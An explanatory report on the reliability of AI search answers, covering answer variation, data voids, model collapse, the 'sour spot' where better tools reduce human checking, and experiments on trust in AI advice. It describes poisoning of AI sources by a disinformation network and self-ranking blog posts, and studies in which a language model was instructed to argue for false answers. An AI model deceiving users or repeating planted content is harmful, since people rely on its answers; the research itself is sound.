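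Such variation is common in Google's AI answers. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested AI Overviews and AI Mode from May 19 to July 1, 2026, using accounts set up as children's. Its report, *Google Search*, gives both features the nonprofit's worst rating, mainly because of how they responded to users in crisis. The report also found that when testers repeated the same history questions, 43% of the repeats produced materially different answers. For example, when asked who created the first accurate world map, AI Overviews focused on European mapmakers in one answer and included a wider group in another.

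The 43% includes differences in depth and perspective as well as accuracy, so it is not an error rate. Testers rated 92% of the history answers adequate or better, so many of the differing answers must have been acceptable. On questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, and AI Mode 90% to 100%. The test plan for recent facts had only 280 prompts, covering both features and several kinds of question, so a difference of five points may be only a few answers.

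The sources behind an answer vary even more. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, put 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Gemini, ChatGPT's search and Perplexity once a day for nine days. To compare two replies to the same query, Sielinski divided the number of websites that both cited by the number that either cited:

overlap = sites cited in both replies / sites cited in at least one

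The typical overlap between the sites cited in two Perplexity replies was 0.5, measured as the number of sites cited in both replies divided by the number cited in either. For example, two replies that cite six sites each and share four have an overlap of 4/8. The typical overlap was between 0.33 and 0.40 for ChatGPT and about 0.3 for Gemini. Two Gemini replies cited exactly the same sites in at most 1 in 1,000 comparisons.

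Sielinski also repeated the queries about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for most web pages to change. The share of Gemini's citations that went to the magazine *Runner's World* still varied between 5.3% and 7.7%. Sielinski works for a company that measures such citations. He did not check whether the answers were right, and two replies can cite different sites but give the same correct answer. However, a reader who returns to check a source may find that the tool no longer cites it.

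The best way to recognize a real change is to measure how much the results vary when nothing is known to have changed. Searchable did this for the brands that ChatGPT cited most often. The most-cited brand changed in 77% of Searchable's lists between periods before and after August 8, but it had also changed in 62% of them between two periods before that date. The fall in Reddit's citations stands out much more clearly from the usual variation. In Sielinski's data, the share of ChatGPT's top source on multivitamins varied by a factor of almost two over nine days, while Reddit's share fell by a factor of seven within about a week and stayed low.

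A real fault can also look like ordinary variation between answers. Anthropic's third bug, for example, could cause a bad reply to a prompt that had worked a moment earlier. Users who reported it would have had trouble proving that anything was wrong, because the answer might be fine when they tried again.

In NewsGuard's audits, the share of Perplexity's answers that were false rose from zero to almost half. The Decoder (2025) reports that NewsGuard attributes the general rise in false answers to tools adding web search and no longer refusing to answer. That doesn't fit Perplexity, which was a search tool from the start and had refused nothing in the first audit. Harder claims, a new model or worse sources could each have contributed, but nobody has published a test that separates their effects.

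### Pages written to mislead

A tool's answers can get worse after its release because someone publishes a new page that the tool draws on. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that, according to The Decoder, aims to flood the internet with disinformation for AI tools to pick up. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting these sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Blocking a list of sites is therefore not enough if the same text appears elsewhere.

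The false "flock of sheep" story about Moldova's Igor Grosu, which NewsGuard tested, also came from this network. It is unclear how much the network contributed to the chatbots' errors, because the story also spread on social media, and Perplexity cited posts there. To find out, researchers would need to compare false stories the network promoted with similar ones it did not.

False pages have the most influence in a data void, a topic on which the tool finds little else. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately published a false article on a personal website, ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The ranking was based on an invented contest in South Dakota and put Germain first. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with Pierre-Louis, Germain says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24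 hours. During the interview, Pierre-Louis searched for the best traffic cops at hula-hooping, and an AI Overview named officers Germain had made up.

The stunt shows that manipulation is easy but not that it is common, because almost nobody would ask these questions without having heard of the pages. Manipulation also became harder once other pages covered the topic. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article about a contest in Paris, the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had by then repeated the South Dakota story, including the BBC's own report, even though it said the story was false.

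Companies have a better reason to try the same thing. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. The figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT accepted the ranking or whether the product was bad. Germain also found examples in health and personal finance, including claims about a medical product that came from a fake study.

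A question about an event that never happened can create a data void without a manipulator. When Common Sense Media asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday," AI Overviews described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. Over a range of such questions, AI Overviews rejected the false premise about half the time, compared with about 80% for AI Mode. Both features can search the same web, so missing pages cannot fully explain the false answers. A tool can also respond to a lack of evidence by questioning the premise.

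A tool's answers can also get worse because information goes out of date. Both Google features sometimes sent people with eating disorders to a helpline that has been disconnected since 2023. Common Sense Media did not establish whether the old number came from a web page or from the model's training data.

New pages can improve answers too. Full Fact listed far fewer major errors when it repeated its questions after publishing its fact-checks. The questions and tools were the same both times, but Full Fact had no comparison group of claims without a fact-check, and corrections by other outlets may explain some of the improvement. The result still suggests that answers improve when reliable pages fill a data void, whoever writes them. As the hot-dog case shows, a tool must also interpret the correction properly and not just count it as another page about the contest.

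### The "model collapse" argument

Some people expect a more general decline as AI-written text fills the web. "Model collapse" is what can happen when language models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Suppose that 1% of a model's output mentions some rare fact, and that the next model learns only from 100 texts by the first. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%

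When each new model is trained only on text written by the previous one, any fact missing from the first model's text is lost to every later model. Rare facts disappear one by one, while common ones survive. Later models can also learn the first model's errors as facts. The effect is much weaker if developers keep the original human-written text in the training data, because a fact lost in one generation can then return in the next.

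In May 2025, the technology writer Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols claimed in The Register that model collapse was already making AI search worse. His article, excerpted in Slashdot's *'Some Signs of AI Model Collapse Begin To Reveal Themselves'* (2025), cites a 2024 *Nature* paper on models that learn from their own output, but its evidence about search is his own experience. When he asked several AI tools for companies' financial results, they often took slightly wrong figures from sites that summarize business reports. The answers were right when he asked for results only from 10-Ks, the annual reports that US public companies must file.

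Naming a better source fixed the answers, which suggests that the errors came from the choice of sources and not from a lost ability to handle financial facts. The tools could find and read the right documents but used worse ones when the question didn't specify a source. The experiments on model collapse concern what a model learns in training, so they can't show why a tool picks one web page over another.

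Vaughan-Nichols also cites Altman's statement that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That figure doesn't show how much of the text later models learned from. Developers can filter their training data, and they would probably notice a severe collapse when they test a model before release. A mild collapse should first affect answers to questions about obscure facts that models answer from memory. But the best models have improved greatly since 2025 on AA-Omniscience, a test made up of hard questions of that kind.

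Mass-produced text can make a tool's answers worse if the tool retrieves it. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard had flagged 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages, many with names that sound like those of real news outlets. The number of sites does not show how often AI tools cite them. Of more than 2,100 citations that Common Sense Media checked in Google's AI answers, 30% led to high-quality sources such as universities and government agencies, and 29% led to Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar platforms. These figures come from a single round of checks, so they do not show whether the mix of sources is getting worse.

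Poor source choice is also easier to fix than a collapsed model. When Anthropic was building its research tool, human testers noticed that the tool tended to choose content farms, which publish cheaply produced text to attract search traffic, over academic papers and expert blogs that ranked lower in the results. Adding guidance on source quality to the tool's instructions helped, according to an Anthropic article that Willison quotes, and the company did not have to train a new model.

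## Why can a more accurate tool leave more errors unnoticed?

When a tool improves, people have less reason to check its answers, and the errors they stop catching can outnumber the errors the tool stops making. The sour spot is the range of accuracy in which a tool is good enough that people stop checking it but still wrong often enough to do harm. Simple arithmetic shows that this range can exist. Good evidence shows that people check less when a tool is more reliable. There is much less evidence that they end up with more errors as a result, and no experiment with a language model appears to have found such an increase.

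"Sour spot" is not an established term. *The valley of medium reliability* (Cook, 2018) uses satellite navigation to illustrate the same idea. GPS was once so unreliable that nobody trusted it blindly. It became dangerous once it had improved enough that people trusted it when they shouldn't, and less dangerous as it improved further. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, which covers work by the economist Susan Athey, describes a "sweet spot" where an AI makes bad decisions often enough to keep people attentive.

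### When a check is worth the time

Suppose that a share *e* of a tool's answers are false, that checking an answer takes *c* minutes, that a check catches an error with probability *q*, and that an error nobody catches costs *L* minutes. (Here *c* is the cost of a check, not the harm from a false answer as in the earlier formulas.) The expected cost of each answer is

without checking: *eL*

with checking: *c* + *e*(1 − *q*)*L*

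Checking is therefore cheaper when

*e* > *c*/(*qL*)

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies a similar rule to chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. A stronger check is worth adding when its extra cost is less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time only if the tool's error rate is above 5/(0.8 × 60), or 10.4%. The table compares a tool above this threshold with one below it. The times are invented, but the error rates match those Oumi found in Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and February 2026.

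| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 15% | 9% |
| Does the user check? | Yes | No |
| Errors that slip through | 3% | 9% |
| Expected cost per answer | 6.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Expected cost if a missed error really costs 300 minutes | 14 minutes | 27 minutes |

The user misses three times as many errors with the newer tool, even though it makes fewer. When the error rate is just above the threshold, the user checks the answers, and about 2.1% of them are uncaught errors. Just below the threshold, the user stops checking and that figure jumps to 10.4%. It falls back to 2.1% only when the tool is wrong 2.1% of the time. In this example, the sour spot therefore covers tools that are right about 90% to 98% of the time.

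### Why more missed errors need not mean more harm

A user who knows all four quantities is always better off with the newer tool. If they kept checking every answer, they would miss fewer errors than before. They stop only because the time they save matters more to them than the errors they miss. The expected loss therefore falls from 6.8 to 5.4 minutes even though missed errors triple.

The newer tool can leave a user worse off if they misjudge how much time they lose to a missed error. If they lose 300 minutes but believe they lose 60, they stop checking when they get the newer tool, and their expected time lost per answer rises from 14 to 27 minutes. With the right figure, they would have kept checking and lost about 10 minutes per answer with the newer tool.

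The same thing happens if users judge their own loss correctly but most of the loss falls on somebody else. An employee may lose an hour over a wrong figure while a client loses several. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this conflict between a worker, who bears the effort of checking, and an institution that wants good work. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports on a March 2026 paper about why service workers fail to check AI-written content. The main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors, which suggests that mistakes had little consequence for the workers.

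People can also misjudge how often the tool is wrong. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model to show that better AI improves the joint work of a person and an AI if the person judges the AI's ability correctly. If the person overestimates it, they may cut back their own effort so much that a better AI makes the joint result worse. If they underestimate it, the joint result still improves, but more slowly. Because these findings come from a mathematical model, they show that better AI can make the joint result worse, but not that this is common.

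*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by 16 to 18 percentage points, whether the stakes were high or low. The difference between high and low stakes was well within chance. Higher stakes should make people rely less on unchecked answers, because a larger *L* lowers the threshold, but they can only help people who have some way of telling that the advice is wrong.

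### Why missed errors may not jump

The sudden jump in missed errors depends on the assumption that a person either checks fully or not at all. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) presents an economic model of the market for AI tools in which users instead choose how much effort to put into checking. In one of its examples, users of a cheaper AI model that hallucinates more make up for it by checking more.

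Suppose that each extra minute of checking catches the same proportion of the remaining errors, and that five minutes still catches 80%. A sensible user stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. If each uncaught error loses them 60 minutes, they stop when 5.2% of answers are still uncaught errors, whichever tool they use. They would spend 3.3 minutes checking each answer from the older tool and 1.7 minutes checking each from the newer one. With the newer tool, they would save time and miss no more errors. Real checks are probably somewhere between the two cases, because opening a source and finding the right passage takes some minimum effort.

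The jump also requires that people were checking to begin with. If only half of the older tool's users checked its answers, 9% of its answers would already have been uncaught errors:

15% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 9%

The newer tool could not leave more errors unnoticed than that even if everyone stopped checking. Checking less can do the most damage where people used to be careful, so the argument applies better to a newsroom that checks everything than to people who rarely open a link.

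More errors can also get through because people use a better tool more often. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, someone who asks the older tool 100 questions gets about 15 false answers, while someone who asks the newer one 200 gets about 18. Whether that is worse depends on what they would otherwise have done about the extra 100 questions.

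### Watching for failures that rarely come

Psychologists studied the problem in factories and cockpits long before chatbots existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described operators who monitor an automatic control system and take over if it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

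Operators also lose the skills they need to recognize a fault, so relying on a tool can lower *q* as well as the number of checks. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents and adds that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

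Bainbridge's point about long experience of success applies better to AI answer tools than the half-hour limit, which does not apply directly. A person reading an AI Overview does not have to watch a dial and wait for something to happen, and can decide about each answer separately. The recommendation that automatic systems "should fail obviously" also applies better, because a fluent false answer does not fail obviously.

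Researchers call insufficient monitoring of a reliable system "complacency." *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* applies the term only when a person monitors an automated system less often than they should and this neglect leads to a failure. Someone who stops checking because it is no longer worth the time is not complacent in this sense. The paper describes an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

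*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* treats reduced checking as a logical response to a good record, but one that can lead people to accept more wrong advice. People may check too little when failures are extremely rare. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. AI answer tools fail far more often, so their users have many more chances to learn that the tools can be wrong.

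### Rare errors are harder to see

A better tool may leave more errors unnoticed even if people still check every answer, because people are worse at finding things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this "prevalence effect" in visual searches in 2005, and later found it in newly trained airport screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in people who label data. As targets became rarer, the labelers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one study, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

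Adding reviewers made that result worse. If each of three people misses a target 55% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of them will miss it 57% of the time. A majority vote helps only when each person is more likely than not to be right.

In the worked example, checks catch 80% of the older tool's errors, which leaves unnoticed errors in 3% of its answers. If the user checks every answer from the newer tool but catches less than two-thirds of its errors, that share will be higher than 3%. *Flow-by-Flow* argues on similar grounds that verifying highly accurate output can take more effort. This seems most likely when people only read an answer and wait for something to look wrong. Someone who looks up the date on another page can notice a mismatch even when mismatches are rare.

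An organization can pay people to stay vigilant, but the price rises as errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the "human-AI contracting paradox." In a simple version, a reviewer who has no other stake in the result receives a bonus for each error they catch. For checking to be worth their while, the bonus must be at least

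*c*/(*eq*)

If a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, the bonus for catching an error has to equal 42 minutes' pay to cover the time spent checking when 15% of answers are wrong, 69 minutes' pay at 9%, and more than ten hours' pay at 1%. An organization might then reasonably accept the occasional error, or even use a less reliable AI.

### The recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the best-known experiment on this question, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test, so Dell'Acqua could tell which decisions were right.

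Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI's advice, and learned after each decision whether it was correct. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

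| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that a better AI can reduce effort, although the number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application did not differ reliably between the groups.

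The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored each decision from 1 to 10 by whether it was right and how confident the recruiter was. On that scale, the group with the 75% AI did better by about 0.2 points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

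Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Besides the different percentages, recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some." Collins suspects that any effect came from this wording, but is more confident about the differences in time and effort. Collins also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, in the popular book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results they did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

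The accuracy of the decisions does not show how many of the AI's errors the recruiters accepted, because they could also go wrong by rejecting good advice. We can estimate the two separately. If *f* is the share of recommendations the recruiters followed, *p* the AI's accuracy and *A* the recruiters' accuracy, then

share of AI errors accepted = (*f* + 1 − *p* − *A*)/2

as a share of all applications. This gives about 7% for the 85% AI and 1% for the 75% AI, which is just what the sour spot predicts. The recruiters with the worse AI lost most of the benefit because they also rejected more good advice, on 23% of applications compared with 18%.

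But this estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own caught nearly all of the worse AI's errors. If they had ignored that AI, and their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, more than the 53% in the table. Something about the applications or the measurements must be unusual, so the estimate is at most a hint that more errors went unnoticed with the better AI.

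In Dell'Acqua's theory, as in the worked example, people weigh effort against the risk of a mistake. With a useless AI they do all the work themselves, and a perfect AI needs no help, so decisions are worst when the AI's quality is somewhere in between. In the basic version, a person who makes an effort is always right, which exaggerates what is lost when they stop. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and expects decisions to worsen less if effort makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

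Dell'Acqua concludes that organizations may sometimes get better results from a lower-quality AI. Bainbridge had already warned against making a system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. In a study Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

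### Experiments with newer AI systems

Recent experiments have varied how often an AI is wrong, but mostly to study something other than unnoticed errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) showed people different numbers of errors and used their bids to measure how much they wanted to use the AI, which doesn't show how many errors they missed. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared AI lie detectors that were right 54% and 89% of the time, and its title describes people who trust the AI too little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied an assistant's accuracy mainly to study how people learn from feedback.

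*The Decision to Verify* (2026) is closer to search because its participants used a chatbot to look for information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, each one-unit increase in the study's measure of trust was associated with about 31% lower odds of ending up with the right answer. If people trust better tools more, the remaining errors could therefore do more damage. But the study did not vary the chatbot's accuracy. It compared people who differed in trust, and they may have differed in other ways too.

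The most direct evidence against a large effect comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026). They paid people to classify statements as true or false, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua would predict. But this only slightly reduced how much they found out for themselves, and the reduction did not outweigh the benefit of the AI's information.

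Participants relied on the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment rather than distrust of the AI. The experiment varied one model's confidence from statement to statement, so it does not show what happens when people use a better model for months and form a habit of not checking. The participants' only task was to judge statements, whereas most people who ask a search question want to get on with something else.

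### When a better tool is simply better

Older research on automated aids mostly supports the view that more reliable aids are better. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people with highly reliable aids make faster and more accurate decisions than people with less reliable ones. An aid that is less than about 70% to 75% reliable may be worse than none. People also often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, which makes them check it too much.

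Checking can itself introduce errors. For *HANSEL* (2026), researchers asked people to verify a web agent's answers, half of them wrong, with and without a program that picks out the relevant evidence. Without the program, people submitted the right answer in 61% of the cases where the agent was wrong, but they submitted a wrong answer in 11% of the cases where the agent was right. At those rates, someone who checked every answer from a tool with a 15% error rate would spoil about as many answers as they rescued:

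rescued: 15% × 0.61 ≈ 9%

spoiled: 85% × 0.11 ≈ 9%

With the program, the figures were 68% and 4%, so checking would have raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. These rates are rough, because the difference in accuracy with and without the program was not statistically significant. Still, a person who stops checking a good tool may lose very little accuracy if their checking was careless.

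The problem shrinks as tools become very accurate. If only 1% of answers were wrong, at most 1% could be wrong and go unnoticed, a third of the older tool's rate in the example. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their task, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. But a tool can be accurate enough to avoid the sour spot on one kind of question and still be in it on another.

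People can avoid much of the trade-off if they know which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose the newer tool's 9% error rate consists of 2% on four-fifths of questions and 37% on the rest. If users can tell the two groups of questions apart and check only the second, errors go unnoticed in about 3% of all answers, as with the older tool. The expected time lost falls to less than 3 minutes per answer, compared with 5.4 if they check nothing. Knowledge at Wharton similarly advises organizations to prefer an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over one that is equally reliable at everything.

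Searching without AI also leaves errors unnoticed. In NPR's test with foreign propaganda, pages of ordinary search results repeated the false story unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. Someone who would get 12% of answers wrong by reading ordinary results would do better with a tool that has a 9% error rate, even without checking its answers, although a careful user of the older tool would have missed errors in only 3% of answers.

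## Do people learn how far an AI tool can be trusted?

People can learn within a few questions how far to rely on an AI tool, but in the most direct experiments they did so only when they found out after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback, they followed an AI that had been wrong every time about as often as one that had been right every time. People get little such feedback in everyday searches, so they can easily misjudge how often a tool is wrong, and therefore whether its answers are worth checking.

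### Five questions with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The questions were hard enough that people in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five questions with an adviser by text message and answered those five again.

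The adviser was a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The last three columns of the table show how many participants then switched to the adviser's answer, grouped by its record on the first four.

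| Experiment | People | Feedback | Confidence before fifth conversation | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 had 420 participants in all and Experiment 4 had 386. The table leaves out people who saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and those who talked with a human adviser or acted as one.

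In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they grew warier of the adviser that was always wrong. When it disagreed with them, 56% accepted its answer on the first question and 35% on the fourth. The figure rose to 61% on the fifth, probably because the researchers had picked a question the participant was very unsure about. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

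The adviser was right on about half of the fifth questions, and so were the participants before they talked to it. In Experiment 1, following it reduced their accuracy only slightly, from 51% to 47%. The high percentages in these two experiments therefore do not mean that people were foolish.

In Experiment 3, a harder test, the researchers randomly chose which participants would get feedback. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Without feedback, 48% switched when the adviser had always been wrong before, and 38% when it had always been right. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the worse adviser.

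With feedback, only 21% gave in to the adviser with the bad record, but 67% gave in to the one with the perfect record. These people had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable, and it then misled them more often than it misled people who had received no feedback (38%). That gap is larger than the margin of error, which is about 19 points for groups of this size, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Feedback taught people how good the adviser had been but did not help them notice when a good adviser made a mistake, which is the difficulty in the sour spot.

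People without feedback noticed some errors. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting several false claims did not make them less likely to follow the same adviser later. In Experiment 2, participants estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally often.

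### Language models and human advisers

People had high trust in the language model from the start. In Experiment 4, 140 people received advice from GPT-5 and 123 from another participant, and all of them got feedback. Over the five questions, those advised by GPT-5 ended up with its answer 83% of the time, while those advised by a person ended up with that person's answer 65% of the time. The first time people disagreed with their adviser, before the adviser had any track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

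After four right answers in a row, the model persuaded 90% of people, up from 83%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The model that was right half the time persuaded 74% at the first disagreement and 55% on the last question. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and falls when they learn of errors. A good record may still increase trust, since a rate that starts at 83% has little room to rise, and one of the researchers' follow-up comparisons did find an increase.

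The human advisers were a weak comparison for GPT-5. They were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often without knowing much about the subject, and their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5. People might well follow a knowledgeable friend as readily as they follow GPT-5. Participants did not know in advance which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed it was an AI.

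### How sure people were beforehand

In all four experiments, the more confident people were in their own answer, the harder they were to persuade. Jones and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that the model would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% sure of it, and 60% if they were 90% sure.

Whether true answers were more persuasive than false ones also depended on how confident people were. Among people who were 50% sure, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. Among those who were 90% sure, true answers did better by about 17 points. This advantage appeared only in conversation, since the one-line hints, which gave no reasons, were no more persuasive when they were true.

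This gives searchers limited protection, because people mostly look up what they do not know. Confidence was also a poor sign of being right. Participants were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those were wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who described themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

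### Puzzles and searches

In the billiard-ball conversations, the researchers had told the model to persuade people, even of false answers, whereas a search tool's errors are usually accidental. Participants could not look anything up, and they earned nothing extra for right answers, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who needs the information. Most were students at one American university. Their five conversations took place in a single session, so the experiments do not show what people learn from months of use.

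The biggest gap is that no adviser was right nine times in ten, as many current tools are. The chance that such an adviser makes no error in four answers is

0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 66%

About two-thirds of its users would therefore see a perfect record. If they behaved like the participants in Experiment 3, they would be quite easy to mislead on the fifth question, even after prompt and accurate feedback on the first four.

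### Judging an answer by how it reads

A person without feedback can still try to judge each answer on its own merits. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions came from academic tests and trivia quizzes, and the answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

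The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's own, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They looked at two differences, which UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, describes in a summary of the study. The "calibration gap" concerns how closely confidence matches accuracy. To measure it, the researchers sorted answers into groups by stated confidence and averaged the mismatch:

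calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*N*) × |confidence<sub>k</sub> − accuracy<sub>k</sub>|

where *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* the total. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of those are right, the mismatch is 30 points. People's calibration error was much higher than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they thought the answers were better than they were.

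The "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well the models' confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models were more confident in the right one 75% to 78% of the time, but people only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers might be wrong, which readers did not get from the models' explanations.

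In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The longest explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest replies were about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People's confidence separated right from wrong answers 54% of the time after the long explanations, compared with 57% after the short replies. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of the explanations to the model's own confidence, both gaps narrowed.

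The study's design may partly explain the overconfidence. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, perhaps from experience with easier questions, would look badly overconfident in this study. It is harder to explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a mix of easy and hard questions should have made that easier. The models are old, but if newer ones make fewer mistakes in equally fluent prose, the remaining mistakes are probably no easier to spot.

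### The 80% figure

In one widely reported experiment, people who chose to ask an AI followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their three experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

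In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

| | Worked alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54% | 53% |
| Followed its answer, if they opened it | – | 93% | 80% |
| Solved the puzzle (all participants) | 46% | 71% | 32% |

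When the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people consulted it and followed its answer on about 42% of puzzles (0.53 × 0.80). Many of them would have been wrong anyway, because people who worked alone missed 54% of the puzzles and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% shows the harm more clearly. If the chatbot had no effect on people who did not open it, accuracy among those who did fell by about 27 points. Most of the 80% who followed the wrong answer may have accepted one they would have reached themselves, though Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people's readiness to surrender was "pretty shocking."

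Using the chatbot was also sensible on average. Although it was wrong half the time, people who had access to it solved 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. If people had followed it equally often regardless of its accuracy, it would have helped them overall if it was right more than about 36% of the time.
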